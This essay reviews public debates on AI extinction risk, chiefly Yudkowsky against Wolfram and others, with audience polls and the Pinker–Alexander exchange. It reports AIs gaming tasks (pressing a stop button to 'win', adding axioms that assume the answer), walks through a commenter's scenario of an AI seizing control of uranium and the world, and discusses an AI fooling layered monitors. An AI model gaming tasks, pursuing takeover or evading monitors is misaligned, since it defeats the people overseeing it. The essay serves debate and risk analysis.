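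By May 2026, Wolfram was himself describing AIs in terms of purpose. In the livestream, he said that AIs always try to get the result they were asked for as quickly as they can, and will cheat if nobody has ruled the cheat out. If an AI can win a game without playing, by pressing the stop button at the right moment, he said it will. He had seen AIs produce very short proofs by adding an axiom that more or less assumed the answer, which the people who set the problem hadn't thought to forbid.

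This supports Yudkowsky's important claim that training for results produces systems that search for ways to get a result, including ways their users would hate. It doesn't show that these systems have aims that persist after the task ends.

### Is a random goal lethal?

Late in the conversation, Wolfram asked where an AI would get strange goals. He reasoned that training might leave accidental quirks in a system, and concluded that an AI would probably have at least one subgoal that nobody intended. He then asked whether an AI with a goal picked at random from all possible goals would, on average, kill people.

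Wolfram doubted it, and compared the range of possible goals to the range of possible mollusc shells. Nature seems to produce shells of every sort, and each has some place in its environment. He suggested that AIs with all sorts of odd goals might likewise find places in the world, and that people might go on living among them.

The comparison leaves out power. Molluscs with different shells can live side by side because none of them can change the others' surroundings much. Yudkowsky answered with instrumental convergence, which implies that an AI's particular odd goal hardly matters if the AI pursues it hard enough and nothing can stop it.

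"Hard enough" is where some sympathetic listeners got stuck. Yudkowsky likes the example of telling an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell, which he thinks would end in the destruction of the planet for most AIs able to do it. The blogger behind *Thoughts after*, who already believes that AI will kill everyone on the current path, couldn't see why. In the comments, a reader of the post tried to fill in the steps:

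1. Copying a strawberry takes decades of progress in materials science and nanotechnology, and expensive equipment that doesn't exist yet.
2. An AI that wants to be very likely to succeed therefore needs civilization to survive those decades, and a nuclear war might prevent that.
3. If taking over the world is a surer way to prevent war than trusting governments, taking over is the better plan.

The blogger objected that disabling the world's nuclear weapons would take less effort. The reader answered that governments would repair them. Blowing them up wouldn't be enough either, because uranium is an element that explosives can't destroy, and countries have stockpiles and mines. To rule out nuclear war for decades, the AI would have to guard all the uranium by force or be able to persuade every nuclear power to disarm, and an AI that could do either could more or less run the world.

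This illustrates well how a harmless goal can lead to a takeover, but the argument depends heavily on the AI demanding near-certainty over several decades. An AI that settled for a decent attempt with the equipment in the lab, and reported failure if it failed, would never get to step 2. Nearly all people who run research projects work this way. Yudkowsky has to explain why training would instead produce an AI that demands near-certainty.

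At the end, Wolfram told Yudkowsky to firm up his rough calculations, since they didn't share the same intuitions. The blogger found this exasperating, because Yudkowsky had just spent three hours trying to firm up those intuitions. But the request was fair, because "most goals are lethal" sounds like a claim about a proportion, and there is no obvious way to count goals. For a goal like making as many paperclips as possible, there are endless others like making ten paperclips and stopping, or eleven and stopping. Even a good count wouldn't show which goals training tends to produce.

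Asking about the average goal may also have made the problem look easier than it is. Suppose each unintended goal has a 10 percent chance of being lethal. If an AI has ten such goals and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is lethal is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. With 22 goals, it's about 90 percent. But the goals of a single system aren't independent, and one that requires living people could restrain the others. These numbers are only an illustration, but Wolfram wanted roughly this sort of estimate and didn't get one.

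### Would it be bad if AI replaced people?

They had spent more than half of the first hour on a more basic question. Wolfram asked what would be wrong with AI replacing humans, and by whose standard, since species have replaced one another throughout the history of life. When Yudkowsky said that AI would do bad things, Wolfram tended to ask what "bad" really is.

Yudkowsky cares whether anyone in the future is conscious, enjoys being alive and cares about others, but he doesn't insist that they be made of flesh. He thinks an AI with more or less arbitrary goals would have no reason to create such beings, so humanity would be replaced by something that nobody, humans included, had reason to value. Wolfram finds it hard to separate what has value from what doesn't. If computation as rich as a brain's is going on everywhere, it isn't obvious why a brain's computation matters more than a rock's.

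Wolfram could have answered his own question with his view of ethics, though he didn't. In the interview with The Trajectory, he suggests that goodness, suffering and moral progress may not extend beyond the present human context. If so, no standard outside humanity makes extinction good or bad, and humans can judge it only by their own standards, by which everyone dying is about as bad as any outcome could be. It is still sensible for people to avoid being killed, even if they doubt that morality applies to weather systems.

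When they discussed physics, Wolfram argued that an AI that thinks a million times faster might have a completely alien but valid conception of space, but that to us it would still appear to obey our physics. The blogger agreed with both points and thought the second settled the matter, because people can work out in their own terms whether an AI will kill them.

### What listeners thought, and what Wolfram has said since

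Most of the commenters on *Thoughts after* blamed Wolfram for how long everything took. One said he hadn't done the reading and kept going off on irrelevant diversions. Another called him deliberately obtuse and, paraphrasing from memory, said Yudkowsky had complained that he was saying the forest was on fire and Wolfram wanted to define fire first. The blogger was "incredibly frustrated" by the first hour but enjoyed much of the rest, and thought Wolfram might never have got near the point without the digressions. A viewer elsewhere defended Wolfram, saying he was doing what scientists do with a new idea, picking at every detail even when he felt like agreeing.

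The commenter who complained about the fire also criticized Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky's style doesn't persuade people who are new to his ideas, and that he stays too long on contrived examples when he should be checking that the other person is following. That seems right, since Yudkowsky took about two hours of a four-hour conversation with an intelligent and patient listener to establish what he meant by a goal.

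Bill Benzon (2024) was kinder to both in *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk*. He had expected them to talk past each other, and they sometimes did, but he thought they worked hard to understand each other when that happened. He found the fourth hour the most interesting and guessed that everything worthwhile about computation and AI risk would fit into 2,000 words.

People disagreed about who had won. Some supporters of faster AI development announced on Twitter that Wolfram had destroyed Yudkowsky. A commenter doubted that they had watched any of the debate and pointed to the closing remarks. Wolfram said there that he could be convinced and that he now understood Yudkowsky's point better, which fell well short of agreeing with him.

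Wolfram also said that he couldn't process it all in real time. In response, one commenter gave a 20 percent chance that within 18 months Wolfram would publicly oppose allowing ambitious frontier AI research to continue, and a 6 percent chance that he would become more optimistic. The commenter thought he would most likely go quiet on the subject or remain curious and noncommittal.

The 18 months ended in May 2026, and the last of these looks closest. In the livestream that month, Wolfram worried about particular uses of AI. He said it makes no sense to let a one-dollar AI decide where $100 million goes when a person could spend $50,000 worth of time on the decision. He thought autonomous weapons were a harder case, because the decisions may soon have to be made faster than humans can make them. He also suspected that people hand over more control by lazily following an AI's suggestions than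 by formally putting it in charge. None of this is a call to stop. None of the ten essays Wolfram posted between November 2025 and August 2026 was about halting frontier AI. In one, from February, he offered his company's technology as a foundation for other companies' language models.

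## What did the other debates add, and do live debates change minds?

Hotz and Wolfram said little about Yudkowsky's proposed treaty, but several of his other opponents objected to it. At the 2023 roundtable, Aaronson said he wasn't ready to support a moratorium backed by threats of war, because he worried about causing one catastrophe while trying to prevent another. Marcus also opposed bombing data centers, though he wanted governments to start drafting treaties before they needed them. He thought the danger depended on how much power people gave AI systems as well as how smart they were.

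### What would a ban cost?

At the Humanity+ panel in January 2026, Max More objected that a ban would also lead to deaths. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If we assume, generously to More, that a friendly superintelligence would end all those deaths on the day it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to up to 60 million deaths. The delay would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, since 0.75 percent of 8 billion is 60 million. A ten-year delay would have to cut it by about 7.5 points. Anyone nearly as worried as Yudkowsky would accept either delay, provided researchers used the time well.

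More's argument is much stronger against a ban with no end date. If the ban outlasts everyone now alive, they all die anyway, only later. Someone who counts only living people and thinks AI could give them vastly longer lives might accept terrible odds to build it, but someone who also cares whether there are any people in 2200 wouldn't. Yudkowsky told the panel that they differed over predictions, not values, but this disagreement seems at least partly about values.

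More's other worry was that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent AI development. When Natasha Vita-More asked about countries that cheat, Yudkowsky imagined the United States and China agreeing to a ban, North Korea building AI anyway, and the two powers bombing its data centers with conventional weapons. According to Mindplex, he would call this a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war.

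Anders Sandberg thought treaties have more force than people expect, thanks to dull hundred-page documents that outsiders don't read. But he said AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, because it keeps getting smaller and more efficient, while enriching uranium takes enormous plants. Yudkowsky had partly conceded this in 2023, when he told Hughes that training runs shouldn't exceed the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and that the limit might have to fall as algorithms improved. A treaty that at first requires monitoring only a few giant data centers could end up requiring it for fairly ordinary computers. That would take a lot of control, as More argued. Whether it's worth it depends on how likely extinction is, which is a separate question from how hard the treaty would be to enforce.

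### Different AIs and imperfect safeguards

More also asked why AIs with different starting points, training and pressures would all end up harming people, when some might settle for good-enough results. In the unsigned summary by Stellar Moments, Yudkowsky answers that an AI with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to you, will look the same to you as an AI with one. He compares it to Bill Gates, who wants many different things but still won't give you a billion dollars.

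This answers part of the question. The AIs don't have to converge on hostility, or on anything else, as long as none of them cares whether people live. But More doubted that none of them would care, and each extra objective is another chance for one that favors people. Gates is also an awkward example. He won't give a random stranger a billion dollars, but he has given tens of billions to strangers as a group, and he isn't trying to kill anyone for their land. Laws restrain him, as they might not restrain a superintelligence, but he is also restrained by wanting some things that are good for other people. Yudkowsky needs a reason to think that training won't give AIs even a few wants like that.

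Sandberg didn't expect anyone to prove a superintelligence perfectly safe. He would rely on what safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is a slice with holes, and a disaster happens only when the holes all line up. Suppose there are five safeguards, each stops 90 percent of dangerous events, and they fail independently. One event in 100,000 gets through. If the world's AIs cause a thousand such events a year, the chance of disaster is about 1 percent a year, or 63 percent over a century. Two more layers would bring the century's risk down to about 1 percent. Sandberg conceded that the safeguards would eventually fail, and said the practical question was whether people could build enough layers.

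But the layers may not fail independently. An AI looking for a way through could be clever enough to fool one monitor, and may then fool the others for the same reason. Yudkowsky made a related point about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. He compared it to playing a game against an alien whose mind you've learned to read, when the alien is smarter than you and getting smarter. His direct answer to Sandberg was weaker. He mostly repeated the title of his book, which is no reason to think that many good layers couldn't contain an AI only slightly more capable than people.

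Sandberg also contrasted nuclear weapons, which need central control, with computer viruses, which antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep in check without it. He guessed that AI was somewhere in between. But people are still around to patch the hole after a virus gets through, and they might not be after an AI disaster.

Vita-More wanted humans to give some weight to what AIs prefer, because partners who never benefit from a deal stop cooperating. That is sensible advice for dealing with AIs that need human cooperation, but Yudkowsky is worried about AIs that don't. On its event page, the Human+ AI Project complains that his metaphors ignore feedback, oversight and adaptive design, and "collapse possibility into inevitability." The second complaint is a fair criticism of the metaphors, which show how a disaster could happen but not how likely it is.

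Sandberg did get Yudkowsky to say what he would trust. Yudkowsky had told the panel that any black-box route to superintelligence, meaning one whose inner workings nobody understands, would end badly. But he had some hope for making humans smarter, and was fairly receptive to Sandberg's idea of copying human brains into software. A hundred "extremely paranoid" copies could alter one of the group, watch what changed, and carefully work up to greater intelligence.

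Mindplex's reviewer pointed out that brains are black boxes too, so opacity can't be Yudkowsky's whole objection to AI. He trusts brains because many humans start out friendly, and because he thinks people could tell whether they had made a person smarter. He doesn't think they can tell whether an AI that says the right things today will still be on their side once it is vastly smarter. So a lot depends on whether today's mostly well-behaved AIs are decent the way a person can be, or have only learned to talk that way.

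### The $10,000 debate

Yudkowsky's opponent in May 2026, known as 47F, barely argued about any of this. He said he directed an AI lab. He put the $10,000 in escrow, and Yudkowsky would receive it just for showing up. Before the recording, 47F predicted that the host would refuse to post the debate. Shapira found the prediction ridiculous, and the debate appeared on YouTube.

A viewer later made a transcript with speech-to-text software and had an AI model, Claude, fact-check it and comment on it. According to this AI-written commentary, 47F opened by announcing that he forfeited and that the debate was over, but the two then went on for about 50 minutes. 47F's main charge was that Yudkowsky's rhetoric could lead someone to attack AI researchers. He demanded that Yudkowsky disavow violence. Yudkowsky did so immediately and several times, but 47F replied that he would still be to blame for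 any violence that happened.

The worry is reasonable, because telling people that a company is about to kill their children could push somebody to violence, whatever the speaker intends. But it has no bearing on whether the company is dangerous, and Yudkowsky's argument gives nobody a reason to attack a lab. He told Hughes that a shutdown has to be worldwide, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. An attack on one company wouldn't stop the others from building one.

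47F also said that Yudkowsky shouldn't make confident forecasts because the future is unpredictable. Yudkowsky answered with the lottery-ticket comparison that MIRI also uses. The comparison refutes 47F's principle, which would also rule out confidence that AI is safe, but it doesn't establish doom.

47F caught one technical slip. Yudkowsky had described transformers, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, as merely matrix multiplications, and he conceded that they also contain other operations. For most of his other claims, 47F told the audience to "ask your clanker," meaning their AI assistant. According to the AI-written commentary, Yudkowsky won easily because 47F hardly made a case, but Yudkowsky should not have interrupted or gotten drawn into an argument about whom he would authorize to kill 47F.

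Several human viewers also thought Yudkowsky was the serious one, although he wore a steampunk costume. One reader of the blog defenderofthebasic, who had only listened to the audio, said that 47F brought nicknames and puns but few facts. Another thought 47F had never wanted a debate and was making a public demand, but blamed Yudkowsky for starting the fight with his "hyperbolic certainty."

A writer who shares Yudkowsky's fear of extinction wanted him to stop making public appearances and stick to writing. The writer granted that Yudkowsky may have seemed sane next to 47F, but argued that well-known people usually choose their opponents carefully to protect their reputations, and that Yudkowsky has no degree to fall back on when an event turns into a farce.

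That criticism seems right about this debate, even if the plea goes too far. Yudkowsky had set the fee as a test of good faith. Someone who pays $10,000 clearly wants a debate badly, but may not have an argument. Asking challengers to write down which of the four claims they reject, and why, would have been a cheaper and better test.

### Do audiences change their minds?

Comments like these come from people who felt strongly enough to post them. Before-and-after polls of a whole audience are better evidence, but they are rare.

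The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on AI in June 2023. Yudkowsky did not take part. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Support for the motion went from 67 percent before the debate to about 64 percent afterward. The series scores a debate by the change in the vote, so the skeptics won even though most of the audience still disagreed with them.

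A net change of about three points could mean that three people in a hundred switched sides, or that many more switched in both directions and nearly canceled out. The vote is also a poor measure of support for Yudkowsky's position. Someone who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction could vote for the motion while being very far from thinking that everyone dies.

The other poll comes from a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. It matched the answers 89 attendees gave before and after the talk, and their median estimate of the risk afterward was 70 percent. That is high, but these people had chosen to hear the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so many of them may have been worried already. Soares also had no opponent, so the result is much better evidence of what a sympathetic audience believes after hearing the case unopposed than of whether the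 case holds up against a rebuttal.

Neither the Munk vote nor the Harvard survey shows that debates change many minds for long. A better experiment would randomly assign people to hear either the talk or a debate, and ask for their views again several months later.

### Finding the disagreement

Daniel Miessler thought Hotz had lost, but his more basic complaint was that debates like these never isolate what the two sides disagree about. The video maker Ross Scott ran into this problem when he debated Yudkowsky. In the notes to Accursed Farms' *Discussion / debate with AI expert Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Scott says that he isn't good at thinking on the fly and that two of his key points got a little lost. He then states the main disagreement, which is that Yudkowsky expects ever more refined AI to make the jump to actual intelligence and Scott doesn't.

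Yudkowsky tried a different approach in August 2026, in a 90-minute debate with Geoffrey Irving at the ILIAD III conference. Irving is chief scientist at the alignment organization Resolution and used to work at Britain's AI Security Institute. The LessWrong user gustaf (2026) records in *Transcript* that Yudkowsky began by suggesting he and Irving take turns stating beliefs the other might reject. The listener would show how strongly he disagreed by how high he held his hand. Yudkowsky went first and said that aligning superintelligence is probably beyond the reach of current human institutions, or anything much like them. Irving held his hand up high, so they had found a major disagreement in about 80 seconds.

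Two months later, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. Most people would find that just as alarming as MIRI's 90 percent or more. But the two men's disagreement about how hard alignment is matters a lot for what to do, because Irving's research might save everyone if alignment is merely very hard, while only a halt can help if it's out of reach.

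In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who moderated the Hotz debate, hosted a conversation that made more progress than that debate did. It was with Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, one of the three critics who wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Patel had expected the two to debate, but they agreed about much more than he had thought they would (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50, but both thought that either number was high enough to need a serious plan.

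They also disagreed about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice, which is similar to what Yudkowsky and the transhumanists disagreed about. Both made predictions for 2027 that listeners can check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AIs that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Others reject the live format altogether. On September 20, 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate with an audience vote and money at stake. Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool," because they turn a complicated issue into a choice between two sides and reward the best put-downs.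 He thought people should bet on verifiable predictions, not on who sways the crowd. Pinker had done only one debate of this kind, also for the Munk series. His side won, but he says that Malcolm Gladwell opened it by calling his hair effeminate.

Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said that hadn't been his aim. He thought Pinker's writing on AI was dishonorable, and he wanted a debate as a substitute for a duel, which California doesn't allow. He wanted to read Pinker's own words back to him on a stage and ask "Really?" after every sentence.

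He could do much of that in a letter, and give dates. In 2022, Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add one. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and says Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 solved the problem easily. In 2023, Pinker said he doubted that the technology would improve exponentially.

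Pinker used a similar tactic. His long answer of November 23, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander helped write, in which an AI wipes out humanity. Pinker remarks that Alexander and his coauthors had called 2027 their most likely year, and that 2027 was about six weeks away. But that was their most likely year for human-level AI, and the passage Pinker quotes at the top of his essay puts the killing in mid-2030. Readers can scroll up and notice this, which an audience in a theater couldn't have done.
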